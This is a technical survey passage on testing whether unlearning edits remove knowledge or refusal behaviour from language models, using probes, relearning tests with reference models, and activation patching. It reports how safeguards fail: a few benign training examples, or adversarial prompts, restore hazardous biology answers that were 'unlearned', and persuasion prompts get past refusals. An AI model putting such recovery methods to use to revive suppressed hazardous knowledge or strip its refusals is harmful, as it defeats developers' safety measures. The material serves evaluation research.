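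Across the methods, scores from the answer letters' logits closely followed scores from the written answers, so the logits added little information. If the answers had been stored in the models but not written in the required form, the logit scores should have been much higher.

The probe results depended on the unlearning method. After RMU, the probes found no meaningful information about the answers at any layer. After ELM, the probes, logits and written answers all became much more accurate when Jang and colleagues presented the same questions differently, and the written answers reached 57.3%. The weights must still have contained the knowledge, but the vectors that the probes read did not contain it when the questions were in their original form. Someone who had probed the ELM model with only the standard questions could have mistaken suppression for removal.

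Nobody has a version of Zephyr trained without hazardous biology, so this comparison has no reference model. Studies of image classifiers do, because it is cheap to retrain a small classifier without one class of pictures. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, made classifiers forget a class and then, like Yong and colleagues, probed them by training a new final layer. The table covers two of their three collections of small pictures, CIFAR-10 with ten classes and CIFAR-100 with a hundred. It shows how often the models recognized the forgotten class, with three of the unlearning methods in the last rows:

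| Image classifier | CIFAR-10, output | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-100, output | CIFAR-100, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.0% | 94.0% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Reference model | 0% | 77.4% | 0% | 85.2% |
| Random-label | 0% | 92.5% | 0% | 79.0% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 74.8% | 0.2% | 72.4% |
| NegGrad+ | 0% | 67.1% | 0% | 67.2% |

The random-label method trains the model to give wrong labels to the pictures it should forget. On CIFAR-10, the output accuracy fell to nearly zero within the first few training steps, while the probe's accuracy hardly changed throughout. The gap between 0% at the output and 92.5% under the probe appears to prove that the model forgot nothing.

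Comparison with the reference model greatly weakens that conclusion. The reference model was never trained on the forgotten class, yet the probe recognized the class 77.4% of the time, because the class resembles others in the training data and the probe learns from labeled examples. The random-label method still did badly against the reference model, with about 91% of the original excess remaining. SCRUB, which had also come close to the reference model in the experiments by Yong and colleagues, scored slightly below it.

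On CIFAR-100, the reference model scored higher than the original, so the share-remaining formula gives no meaningful result there. The probe score of 79.0% after random-label training is therefore no evidence that knowledge of the class survived. Without the reference model, a researcher would have seen that this score was above the original model's and concluded that the knowledge had survived.

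The size of the gap also depends on how much the probe itself can learn. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, used a much simpler reading. They averaged the internal vectors of just five pictures from the forgotten class, then checked whether new pictures of that class lay closer to this average than to those of the other classes. They also included a network with random weights that had never been trained at all:

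| Image classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random-label, all weights free to change | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Random-label, only selected weights free to change | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Reference model | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained network | 25.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the edited models were about 52 percentage points above the reference model, compared with 15 points for random-label training in the study by Gao and colleagues. The results probably differ because five pictures provide little training, so the reading succeeds only if the model already groups the forgotten class together. A probe trained on thousands of labeled pictures can learn to recognize the class almost by itself. The simpler reading is therefore the better detector here, though the two studies also differ in other details.

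On CIFAR-100 the simpler reading was useless, because even the reference model scored barely above an untrained network. Habbati and colleagues warn that the small differences there are not evidence that the edits worked as well as retraining.

Researchers disagree about what an edit should aim for. Gao and colleagues propose a family of methods that push the probe's accuracy well below the reference model's, in one case to 31.2% on CIFAR-10, and they count this as an improvement. It might be one for dangerous knowledge, where a developer would want the model to do worse than one that never learned the material. But it doesn't make the model resemble one that never saw the data, so a data owner who wants no trace of the deletion would have reason to object. In the CIFAR-10 case, the model's output also still named the forgotten class 12.9% of the time.

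### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Probing for refusal is difficult mainly because harmful requests and refused requests mostly overlap, so a probe trained on them could be detecting either property. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two properties by using harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless instructions that it refused.

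The researchers recorded the internal vectors at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's message. They chose these positions because models refused harmful instructions much less often without the formatting tokens, which suggested that the refusal forms at those tokens.

At each position, they first located the cluster of vectors from refused harmful instructions and the cluster from accepted harmless ones. Then they checked which cluster the exceptions were closer to:

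| Instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model accepted it | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless, but the model refused it | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

The vectors at the end of the instruction cluster by harmfulness, whatever the model does next, while those at the end of the prompt cluster by whether the model is about to refuse.

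The harmfulness direction is the center of the harmful cluster minus the center of the harmless one, and the refusal direction is the same difference for refused and accepted instructions. Zhao and colleagues found that the two directions are nearly at right angles in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. *HARC* (2026) found the same separation in five model families.

Adding either direction to the vectors of a harmless instruction makes the model refuse it, so refusals alone can't show that the directions represent different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each instruction, asking whether the instruction could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request to bake a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it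 at "No".

The "Certainly" half of this result is more convincing than the "No" half. "Certainly" is the opposite of a refusal word, so the harmfulness direction can't have produced it by making refusal words more likely. "No" is the correct answer about the cake, but it also resembles a refusal. When the researchers used a harmful request instead, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction apparently pushes the model toward "No" regardless of the request, so a "No" about the cake doesn't prove that the model's assessment of harm was unchanged.

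A reader commenting on an online summary of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* asked whether answering "No" is a refusal at all. The researchers replied that they measure refusal by searching for typical refusal words, and that the refusal direction may produce such words rather than a true decision to decline. A probe for the medical assistant trained with labels from a word search could therefore miss refusals such as "That is a question for your doctor".

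The result most relevant to removal comes from Zhao and colleagues, who further trained models to accept harmful instructions and then measured the harmfulness signal again. It had hardly changed, even though the models now complied. The researchers also built a detector from this signal and tested it on prompts that use persuasion to get past a model's refusals. In Qwen2, the detector classified 75% of these prompts correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained for the task.

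The evidence suggests that the model's judgment of harmfulness survived the training. It doesn't show that the training only suppressed the disposition to refuse, because that disposition also requires a connection from the judgment to a refusal. Similarly, if someone cuts the wire between a smoke detector and a sprinkler, testing the detector will show that it still senses smoke, but not whether the sprinkler still works or how easily someone could reconnect the two.

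The model may also have learned to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones before it learned to refuse, since the distinction is useful for predicting all kinds of text. We could check this by running a probe on a model that had never learned to refuse. If the signal were equally strong there, its survival after training would not help us tell whether the training removed the refusals or suppressed them.

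The developer of the medical assistant has another reason not to use a harmfulness probe. The refusals of harmless medical questions belong in the second row of the table above. If the assistant behaves like the models that Zhao and colleagues tested, its vectors at the end of such a question already resembled those of harmless instructions before the edit. The probe would then classify the question as harmless in both the original and the edited model, whether or not the edit removed the refusals.

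The developer should instead probe for refusal at the end of the prompt, comparing harmless medical questions that the original model refused with similar ones that it answered. After a successful edit, the probe should no longer separate the two groups better than a classifier that uses only the questions' words. Requests for help with poisoning someone need a separate test, because the edit should preserve both the harmfulness signal and the refusal signal for them.

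### Unused information and missed information

Even a well-controlled probe can find information that the model no longer uses, because information tends to stay in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it.

Fedzechkina and colleagues tested how much unused information remains. They showed three models pictures of colored shapes and asked for one-word answers to questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. Probes on the residual stream could read almost everything about a picture with nearly perfect accuracy, including the colors of objects the question never mentioned, even though the models didn't need those colors to answer.

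Some of the information reached the output. The logits of "Yes" and "No" mainly contained information that affected the answer, such as how blurred the picture was. Probes given more of the highest logits could also read the size and material of the sphere and, to some degree, properties of other objects. Jang and colleagues found that logits added little, but they only compared the logits of the four option letters. A probe trained on many logits might have found more, and an outside auditor could train one without access to the model's internal vectors.

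*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an internal vector into a few components chosen from a large fixed set. One component, which corresponds to words such as "Sorry" and "Oops", was active in 97% of Qwen's refusals, so a probe for refusals could rely on it. Yet the refusals never contained apologies, and adding the component to the vectors didn't make the model apologize. Another component, which corresponds to the word "as", changed the first word in all 30 test cases when added strongly enough. Only adding the components to the vectors revealed which of the two affected what the model wrote.

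The opposite mistake is to conclude that information is gone because a linear probe can't find it. A linear probe can only add up weighted entries, and some simple rules don't fit that form. Suppose two entries of the internal vector determine refusal as follows:

| First entry | Second entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Answer |
| −1 | −1 | Answer |
| 1 | −1 | Refusal |
| −1 | 1 | Refusal |

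The model refuses whenever the product of the two entries is negative, but no straight line separates the refusals from the answers. The best linear probe classifies three of the four cases correctly. A more flexible probe could multiply the entries and classify all four correctly. But it can also learn more from its training examples, which would raise its score on the reference model too and make the comparison less informative.

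An edit can also move information to a different direction in the vector. A probe trained on the original model would then fail on the edited model, while a new probe trained on the edited model would succeed. The developer should try both probes. If the old one still works, the information is in the same form as before, and later layers that haven't changed could presumably still use it.

A probe can also miss a signal because of the examples used to train it. According to the online summary by Zhao and colleagues, the harmfulness direction may vary with the type of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. A harmfulness probe trained on requests about weapons might therefore miss the signal for requests about drugs.

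The choice of questions also matters for refusal, as results from Llama 3.2 3B show. On the same factual questions used for Qwen, a refusal probe beat the best classifier without access to the model by only 2.2 percentage points, which was within the variation between test runs. Llama refused 97.5% of the questions about later events that it couldn't answer correctly, so there were few wrong answers of the same kind for comparison. The probe's advantage was 18 to 25 points on two other sets of factual questions, so a researcher who tested only the first set would have concluded that Llama had no readable refusal signal.

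## Testing how fast the behavior returns with training

Lenses and probes can miss information that is still in a model's weights. For example, Jang and colleagues' probes found nothing after unlearning with the RMU method. But in another RMU experiment, cited in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the edited model scored 29.9% on hazardous biology questions, and further training on five examples from the retain set raised its score to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%.

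Five harmless examples can hardly teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions, so the answers were probably still in the weights. A relearning test applies this reasoning to any behavior, including refusal and deception. If training restores a behavior faster than it teaches that behavior to a model that never had it, part of the behavior remained.

### Savings against a reference model

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus tested his own memory in the 1880s by timing how much faster he relearned lists of syllables that he could no longer recite. The same measure, called savings, works for an edited model:

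savings = 1 − (training steps the edited model needs / training steps the reference model needs)

Suppose the developer trains both models to refuse harmless medical questions, and stops training each one when it refuses 80% of a separate set of questions. If the edited model reaches 80% in 20 steps and the reference model in 200, the savings are 1 − 20/200 = 90%. If both need 200 steps, the savings are zero. If the edited model needs 20 steps and the reference model still hasn't reached 80% when the developer stops at step 200, the savings are at least 90%.

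The comparison is fair only if both models train on the same examples with the same settings. The developer should also repeat it, because results vary between runs. For example, Yong and colleagues measured how long models took to relearn airplanes, and their times give the SSD method savings of 20% to 48%, depending on which runs are compared.

Savings of 90% don't mean that 90% of the mechanism survived, or show which part did. After edit B in the toy model, for example, training would only have to rebuild the signal for medical questions, so the model might relearn the behavior faster than one that also lacked the response to that signal.

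The reference model for the medical assistant should be an assistant that refuses harmful requests but has never refused harmless medical questions. The medical assistant still refuses to help poisoners, so it already has most of what it needs to refuse other requests. A few dozen examples might teach it to refuse medical questions even if the edit had completely removed the old behavior. A reference model with no assistant training would learn to refuse more slowly, which would make the savings look too large.

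### What the training examples can prove

The developer can train on the removed examples themselves, on related examples or on unrelated ones:

| Training examples | If the behavior returns quickly | If it doesn't return |
|---|---|---|
| The removed examples (refusals of medical questions) | Means little without a reference model, because the examples teach the behavior | Good evidence of removal, if the model can still learn other things normally |
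| Related examples (refusals of legal questions) | Something remained, if the reference model doesn't change as much | Weak evidence of removal, because other examples might have worked |
| Unrelated examples (appointment records) | Strong evidence of suppression, and a warning that ordinary customization can undo the edit | Very weak evidence of removal |

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, measured how much the choice matters. They put a model called Yi-6B through 100 deletion requests in a row, using gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make the chosen text less likely. Accuracy on the forget set, which consisted of scientific abstracts and computer code, fell from 78.9% to zero. The table shows the accuracy after further training on three kinds of data, with the amount of data given as a share of the forget set's size:

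| Amount of data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

A researcher who trained the model on only a small amount of unrelated data would have concluded that the edit was permanent. Rewording the prompts, adding examples to them, using a jailbreak and compressing the model to 4 bits also recovered almost nothing.

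But these figures compare the edited model only with the original, and the edit severely damaged the model. Even a slightly gentler version reduced accuracy on the retain set from 65.5% to 6.2%. Any working language model can predict much of an abstract or a program it has never seen, so part of the recovery may come from regaining general ability rather than from recalling particular texts. A reference model's accuracy on the forget set would distinguish the two.

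### Recovery from harmless text and independent facts

In early relearning tests, researchers often trained the model on the removed material itself. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that Lynch and colleagues used the first three Harry Potter books, which directly answer some of the test questions, so the model could have learned a correct answer from the retraining.

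Hu and colleagues therefore wrote training text that didn't contain the answers. For WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, they chose 15 questions, found public articles on related subjects and had a GPT model write general paragraphs from them. They then asked edited versions of Zephyr-7B 70 open-ended questions, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 10. Gradient ascent had brought the average score down to 1.27, and training on the harmless paragraphs raised it to 6.2. When the researchers made the edits with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights, the results were similar for three unlearning methods:

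| Unlearning method | Original model | After the edit | After harmless training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5.92 | 1.67 | 5.2 |
| Gradient difference | 5.92 | 1.09 | 5.2 |
| NPO | 5.92 | 1.00 | 5.08 |

The scores measure how relevant and useful an answer is, so some of the rise could come from the models writing coherent text again. That explanation is less likely to apply to another experiment, in which they trained a model to memorize lists of names where "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly, then edited it until it never wrote the pair. They then trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony", so "Mark" never appeared in the new training text.

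After 17 steps, the model wrote the pair in 100% of the tests when the pair had occurred seven times in the memorized lists, 23% when it had occurred three times and 0% when it had occurred once. Since the new text never supplied "Mark", and the pair that had occurred only once never came back, the difference must come mainly from how strongly the original training had linked the names. Less closely related text brought the pair back less often, in 20% of tests with lists of women's names and 9% with gibberish.

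Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, made the separation between training and test questions stricter. Their definition of removal starts with a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If an edit has truly removed the answer, the edited weights should have been the same, apart from the randomness of training, had the answer been the other year. In symbols:

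I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer, θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the edited weights, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

To estimate this, the researchers collected facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and made a model forget all of them. They then retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. The retraining can undo a general habit of withholding such facts, but it shouldn't teach the model the test answers. The measure compares the edited model with the original after both have had the same retraining:

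recovery rate = edited model's accuracy on the test facts / original model's accuracy on the test facts

The recovery rate was at least 88% for three unlearning methods, including RMU, on facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in its initial training. This figure includes only edits that lowered accuracy on the retain set by 5% or less.

The recovery rate somewhat overstates recovery because guessing also produces some correct answers. If the original model scored 70% on questions with four options, random guessing would score 25%, a recovery rate of 36%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, which is 81% of the way from guessing to the original's score. That is still strong evidence that most of the information had survived.

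Deeb and Roger also trained a model on random birthdays and then used unlearning to remove them. Their results suggest that facts added this way are easier to remove than facts from initial training. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which also add facts about invented authors through further training, may therefore make unlearning methods look better than they are.

### Training steps and learning rate

The number of training steps can affect the outcome as much as the choice of examples. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025), an unlearning benchmark, provides training text with high, medium and low relevance to the forgotten topic. For Harry Potter, these are passages about Harry, passages about wizards and magic, and the meaningless filler text Lorem Ipsum.

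In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) write that recovery in BLUR seemed to follow this order of relevance, but the sets differed in size, so one pass through each gave the models different numbers of training steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement could miss the peak. When they gave every set the same number of steps and took the best result from any step, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. For Harry Potter, even Lorem Ipsum restored about as much as the other two sets.

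More training doesn't always recover more of the behavior. In one TOFU experiment by Hu, Fu and colleagues, the forgotten book titles returned less often once training went past 40 steps. A developer should therefore measure after every few steps. Taking the best of many noisy measurements inflates the result, so the developer has to measure the reference model as often and take its best result too.

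The test also needs to try several learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. A rate that is too low leaves the edit in place, while one that is too high can damage the model before the behavior returns. Deeb and Roger tried several rates and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the test facts. Training both with LoRA and with all the weights free to change is also worthwhile. Yoon and colleagues found that LoRA restored forgotten names faster, although it changes far fewer parameters.

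### Sentence form and shared topic

With the number of training steps equalized, Yoon and colleagues looked for another reason some text restores more than other text. They made a Llama 2 model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors and tested whether it could still give their full names. One training set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, so it matched the test questions in form but not in subject.

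The researchers measured similarity of form by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one sentence into another:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes / length of the longer sentence)

The average similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for the set about the same authors and 0.45 for the set with the same form. After gradient ascent, further training brought back this share of the names:

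| Training steps | Same authors, other questions | Other authors, same question | Reference model, either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

The last column is the most important. The reference model had never seen the ten authors and learned no names from either training set, so the names that returned in the edited model must have come from its own weights. With a target of 80%, the savings are at least 1 − 23/47, or 51%, but this understates the contrast because the reference model made no progress. With only about ten names to recover, each accounts for about ten percentage points, so the differences between 70% and 80% mean little.

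The edit seems to have mainly suppressed the standard wording of the answers. It made "The full name of the author is" much less likely, but lowered the probability of the names themselves less. When the researchers supplied the opening words, the edited model gave the correct name about 90% of the time without further training. Training on other authors' names restored the standard wording, and the forgotten names came back with it.

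The researchers then repeated the edit with each question reworded differently. After 50 steps of this edit, the same training brought back none of the names, and the edit did less harm to the model's other knowledge.

The effect also occurs with longer text, not only with short questions and answers. The researchers replaced the key terms in a biochemistry article with nonsense, so that an enzyme family became a "granular heliocentric family of stalactites". About 24 steps of training on this text restored nearly all of the model's knowledge of the original passage.

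This makes a failed relearning test harder to interpret. Someone who trained only on other facts about the ten authors would have seen no recovery and could have reported that the names were gone. For the medical assistant, training on refusals of legal questions in the old wording might be more revealing than training on ordinary medical text. The reference model needs the same training, because it might also start refusing medical questions after learning to refuse legal ones.

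Yoon and colleagues also compared unlearning methods with training a model to decline to answer. Training the model to decline hid the names sooner, but nearly all of them returned within a few steps of further training. Edits that add a refusal but leave the knowledge in the model appear to be among the easiest to reverse.

### Why unrelated training can restore what an edit erased

Large models are too complicated for anyone to follow a single fact through the weights. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies two-layer networks small enough to read directly. Each network learned several rules, such as "answer yes if inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on", and each rule stood for one piece of knowledge.

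The researchers erased one rule in three ways. Gradient ascent reversed the training on that rule. The task vector method trained the network further on the rule and then subtracted the resulting change from the original weights. Distillation trained a new network, starting from random weights, to copy the old one's answers on examples that didn't involve the rule. The table gives the median number of training rounds, up to 60, until the network recognized 80% of the cases covered by the erased rule:

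| Erasure method | Trained on the erased rule | Trained on all rules | Trained only on the other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (in 46% of runs) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (in 83% of runs) |
| Distillation | 17 | Never | Never |

The distilled network never had the rule, so it can roughly serve as a reference model. Compared with the 17 rounds it needed to learn the rule, the savings are 59% after gradient ascent and 41% after the task vector. The weights support the same conclusion. After gradient ascent and the task vector, the weights still pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the original weights for the erased rule, while the distilled network's weights were nearly at right angles to the originals.

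To find out why the other rules could restore the erased one, the researchers compared two changes in the weights. The first, d₀, is the difference between the erased network and the original. The second, d, is the change during the later training. They split d into a part along the line of d₀ and a part at right angles to it, then calculated:

parallel fraction = length of the part of d along d₀ / length of d

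After erasure with the task vector method and training on the other rules, the average fraction for the erased rule was 0.99 or higher. If the later training had moved the weights at random, the average would have been about 0.3 to 0.4 for rules of four to eight inputs. The fraction doesn't show whether the weights moved toward their original values or away from them, but the return of the rule indicates that they moved back.

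Kodama and colleagues suggest that rules share parts of the network, so an edit that suppresses one rule slightly disturbs the others, and training on the others then pushes the shared parts back to where they were. Recovery from unrelated training was faster when rules had inputs in common. After the task vector method, the median recovery time fell from 14 rounds to 6. Shared parts could also explain why ordinary customization sometimes revives forgotten material in language models, though nobody has traced this process in the weights of a large model.

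### When the test itself supplies the answer

Feng and colleagues object that the training in a relearning test can give a model the knowledge the test is meant to detect. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and gave them to Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed. After training on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, Phi-1.5 did significantly better on the rest. It couldn't have been remembering the answers, so the questions about some authors must have contained clues to the answers about others.

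If an edited model improved in the same way, a researcher could mistake new learning for recovery. The researcher can separate the two by giving the reference model the same training. Suppose the edited model rises from 30% to 60% and the reference model rises from 30% to 45%. New learning can account for 15 of the edited model's 30 points, and only the other 15 are evidence that something remained.

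The size of this correction depends on the test questions. Phi-1.5 could improve on multiple-choice questions by picking up patterns in the options. The reference model in Yoon and colleagues' experiment had to write an invented person's full name, and it never succeeded. The test works best when the answers are practically impossible to guess. Refusing is much easier to learn than a name, so a test on the medical assistant will probably need a large correction.

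The second part of the objection is that recovery speed can depend on the format of the training data. Feng and colleagues took one model that had unlearned biosecurity material from multiple-choice questions and another that had unlearned it from articles, then trained each on both formats. Recovery tended to need fewer examples when the training format matched the one used for unlearning. An evaluator who doesn't know which format the developer used may therefore miss knowledge that is still there.

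The result also depends on how answers are scored. Further training mostly brought the edited models back to the original's accuracy when the researchers scored answers by the most probable option letter, but not when they compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, especially after NPO. Hu, Fu and colleagues had found something similar with RMU, where training restored multiple-choice answers but not sentence completions.

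The recovery from five examples and the 88% rate found by Deeb and Roger are both multiple-choice results, so they are better evidence that information survived than that the models could use it to write a dangerous answer. A model that picks the right letter far more often than a reference model must have some information about the answer, even if it can't write it out.

Feng and colleagues make the same argument about adversarial prompts, strings of tokens that an attacker optimizes to bring out forgotten answers. A 100-token string can hold about 1,500 bits. Encoding the correct letters for 55% of roughly 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits, so in principle the answers could come from the string rather than the model.

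To show that this can happen, they trained a small Llama model until it had memorized the test, then optimized a string on that model using seven questions. Adding the string to the prompts raised the ordinary Llama model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string could contain information from the model that had memorized the answers. An attacker who uses only an edited model can't get information this way unless the edited model still has it, but the attack in question also uses the original model as a guide.

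The researchers recommend that evaluators limit and report how much information a test could introduce, and give results for several formats. Their experiments show that a relearning result can be inconclusive without these controls. These experiments don't cast doubt on results like Yoon and colleagues', where the same training restored names in the edited model but taught the reference model none.

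### When slow relearning misleads

An edit can make a model hard to train without removing the behavior, so slow relearning doesn't prove that the behavior is gone. Deeb and Roger warn that relearning time is unreliable for evaluating methods designed to make further training slower or more difficult. Developers use such methods to protect published weights from tampering. If the medical assistant needed 300 steps to relearn its refusals and the reference model needed 200, the savings would be −50%. A model that had only lost the behavior should need about as many steps as the reference model, so a clearly negative figure suggests that the edit made the model resistant to training or damaged it.

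Some models relearn slowly because the edit damaged them broadly. When Xu and colleagues ran their 100 deletion requests at a learning rate of 0.00003, retraining on the whole forget set restored only 2.1% accuracy on that set. Accuracy on the retain set was 1.8%, so the model had lost nearly everything, and its failure to relearn the forget set is weak evidence about whether the edit targeted the right information. When they ran the deletions at a sixth of that rate, the same retraining restored accuracy to 80% on the forget set and 65% on the retain set.

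They also found a more promising case with WAGLE, a method that changes only the most influential weights. The edit cut accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 27.8% and on the retain set from 65.5% to 51.4%. Training on an equal amount of unrelated data raised forget-set accuracy only to 31.5%. The researchers call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and the qualifier is needed because they tested it only with retain-set and unrelated data. In their main experiments, 10% of the forget set had been enough to restore performance.

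How slowly a behavior returns can depend heavily on the mix of training examples. In the study by Kodama and colleagues, the distilled networks never relearned the erased rule from data covering all the rules, including the erased one, but they relearned it in 17 rounds when trained on examples of that rule alone.

A developer who sees slow relearning can check whether the edit made the model harder to train in general by teaching the edited model and the reference model something new, such as ending every answer with a particular phrase. If the edited model is slow to learn this too, its slowness on medical refusals isn't evidence of removal. If it learns the new habit at the normal speed, removal becomes more plausible, but the edit could still have made refusals in particular harder to relearn. The developer should then try other learning rates, both LoRA and full training, and refusals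 in several wordings. If even one setting brings the behavior back much faster than the reference model learns it, that refutes the claim of removal.

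## Testing by activation patching

A relearning test changes the edited model's weights, so the training can teach the model what the test is meant to detect. Activation patching avoids this problem because it replaces activations without changing the weights. Unlike a probe, it can also show whether a model could use the information in those activations to produce an answer or a refusal.

### Patching within one model

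Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". To find where a model represents the landmark, a researcher would:

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the activations at one layer with the saved ones.
3. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" toward "Paris".
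4. Repeat this for every layer.

Researchers often express the effect as a fraction:

effect = (patched score − unpatched score) / (source score − unpatched score)

The score could be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". If it is −4 for the Colosseum prompt, 4 for the Louvre prompt and 2 after the patch, the effect is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so the effect doesn't measure how the model represents English or questions about places.

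Copying activations from a run that shows a behavior into one that doesn't tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the behavior. Copying the other way tests whether the original activations were necessary to maintain it. Suppose an assistant refuses when it detects either an alarming word or a mention of an overdose. Copying either signal into a run that has neither would trigger a refusal. But in a run that has both, overwriting one would not stop the refusal, because the other would still trigger it. If the assistant refused only when it detected both, the results would be reversed.

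In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used patching to study refusal in three models, each trained to refuse by three different methods. They patched between 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and measured the effect on the gap between refusal and compliance logits. The effect was largest in late layers for every model, but how it built up across layers depended on the training method. A developer therefore can't rely on a study of another model to find the right layer, and should patch every layer.

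Patching within one model doesn't help much in judging an edit. The edited medical assistant answers both "How do I kill head lice?" and "How do I treat head lice?", so there is no difference in output to trace. The developer needs a second model that still refuses the first question.

### Patching between two models

When two models process the same question, any difference between their activations comes from their weights. The developer can copy in several directions:

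| Source of the activations | Model that receives them | What the patch tests |
|---|---|---|
| Edited | Original | Whether the original model's later layers can still get the behavior from the edited model's activations |
| Original | Edited | Whether the edited model's later layers can still produce the behavior when they receive the signal for it |
| Reference | Original | How much of the behavior disappears when the activations come from a model that never learned it |
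| Original or edited | Reference | Whether the activations carry the answer by themselves, since the receiving model doesn't know it |

Copying from the original into the edited model is the easiest to misread. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, did this with three versions of Zephyr-7B that other researchers had edited to forget the biosecurity questions in WMDP. They replaced the edited model's activations at one layer, at every token position, and let its remaining layers finish the computation. Accuracy rose almost to the original model's 65%:

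| Edited model | Accuracy before patching | Accuracy after patching |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 30.6% | 63.2% (layer 6) |
| ELM | 24.3% | 62.5% (layer 7) |
| SimNPO | 46.0% | 65.4% (layer 14) |

The activations copied from the original model supplied the answer, so the patching result doesn't show that the edited models kept the knowledge. To test this, the researchers gave the original model the same questions with the options in a different order, then copied its activations as before. The patched models chose the letter that was correct in the original model's version 61% to 64% of the time, and the letter that was correct in their own version only 11% to 13% of the time.

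This kind of recovery shows only that the later layers can pass an answer on to the output, which a model that never learned the answer can also do. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained a reference model on TOFU without some of the invented authors. Given the preceding words, the model predicted 61% of the tokens in answers about those authors, though many of these tokens were ordinary words. With a single vector copied from the original model at each step, it predicted 100%.

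Patching at the last layer would almost guarantee that result, because only the output step remains. The depth at which patching starts to work is more informative, and Kim and colleagues found that it varied widely from token to token. They conclude that unlearning should stop a model from forming the answer but leave the layers that read it out intact, since even a reference model has those layers.

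### Restoring activations and weights

A 2024 study was among the first to use patching on models trained to forget. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, wanted to know which part of the model such training changes. They started from a common account of the feedforward part of a layer, in which it stores facts in fixed vectors and adds them up in proportions that depend on the text:

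feedforward output = sum of (coefficient × value vector)

The value vectors are weights, while the model computes the coefficients afresh for each text. An edit could suppress a fact by changing the value vectors, the coefficients or the attention outputs. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B to forget well-known subjects such as Harry Potter and the Olympic Games. They then restored one of these three parts at a time from the original model, across five neighboring layers. Restoring the coefficients or attention outputs is activation patching, while restoring the value vectors is called parameter restoration because it copies weights.

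They scored each attempt by how closely the model's logits returned to the original's over the next 30 tokens:

recovery = 1 − (error after restoring / error before restoring)

If the error falls from 5 to 1, for example, recovery is 0.8. The results were:

| Restored part | Highest recovery |
|---|---|
| Value vectors | Below 0.001 |
| Coefficients in the last few layers | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | Above 0.9 |

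Restoring the attention outputs alone gave scores above 0.3. When the researchers held the other parts fixed, the score fell to about 0.08 in Llama and 0.2 in OLMo, so most of the effect came from how the attention outputs changed later coefficients. The researchers concluded that the training had left the stored facts in place and changed how the model retrieves them.

The near-zero score for value vectors is weak evidence for this, because restoring only the value vectors would also have achieved nothing if an edit had damaged both them and the coefficients. The score of 0.8 is better evidence, because it shows that the edited model's own value vectors still work when they receive the original coefficients. But those coefficients came from a model that could produce the answers, so the coefficients themselves may have supplied the answers, as in the experiment with reordered options. The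 study had no reference model to show how much recovery to expect from a model without the facts.

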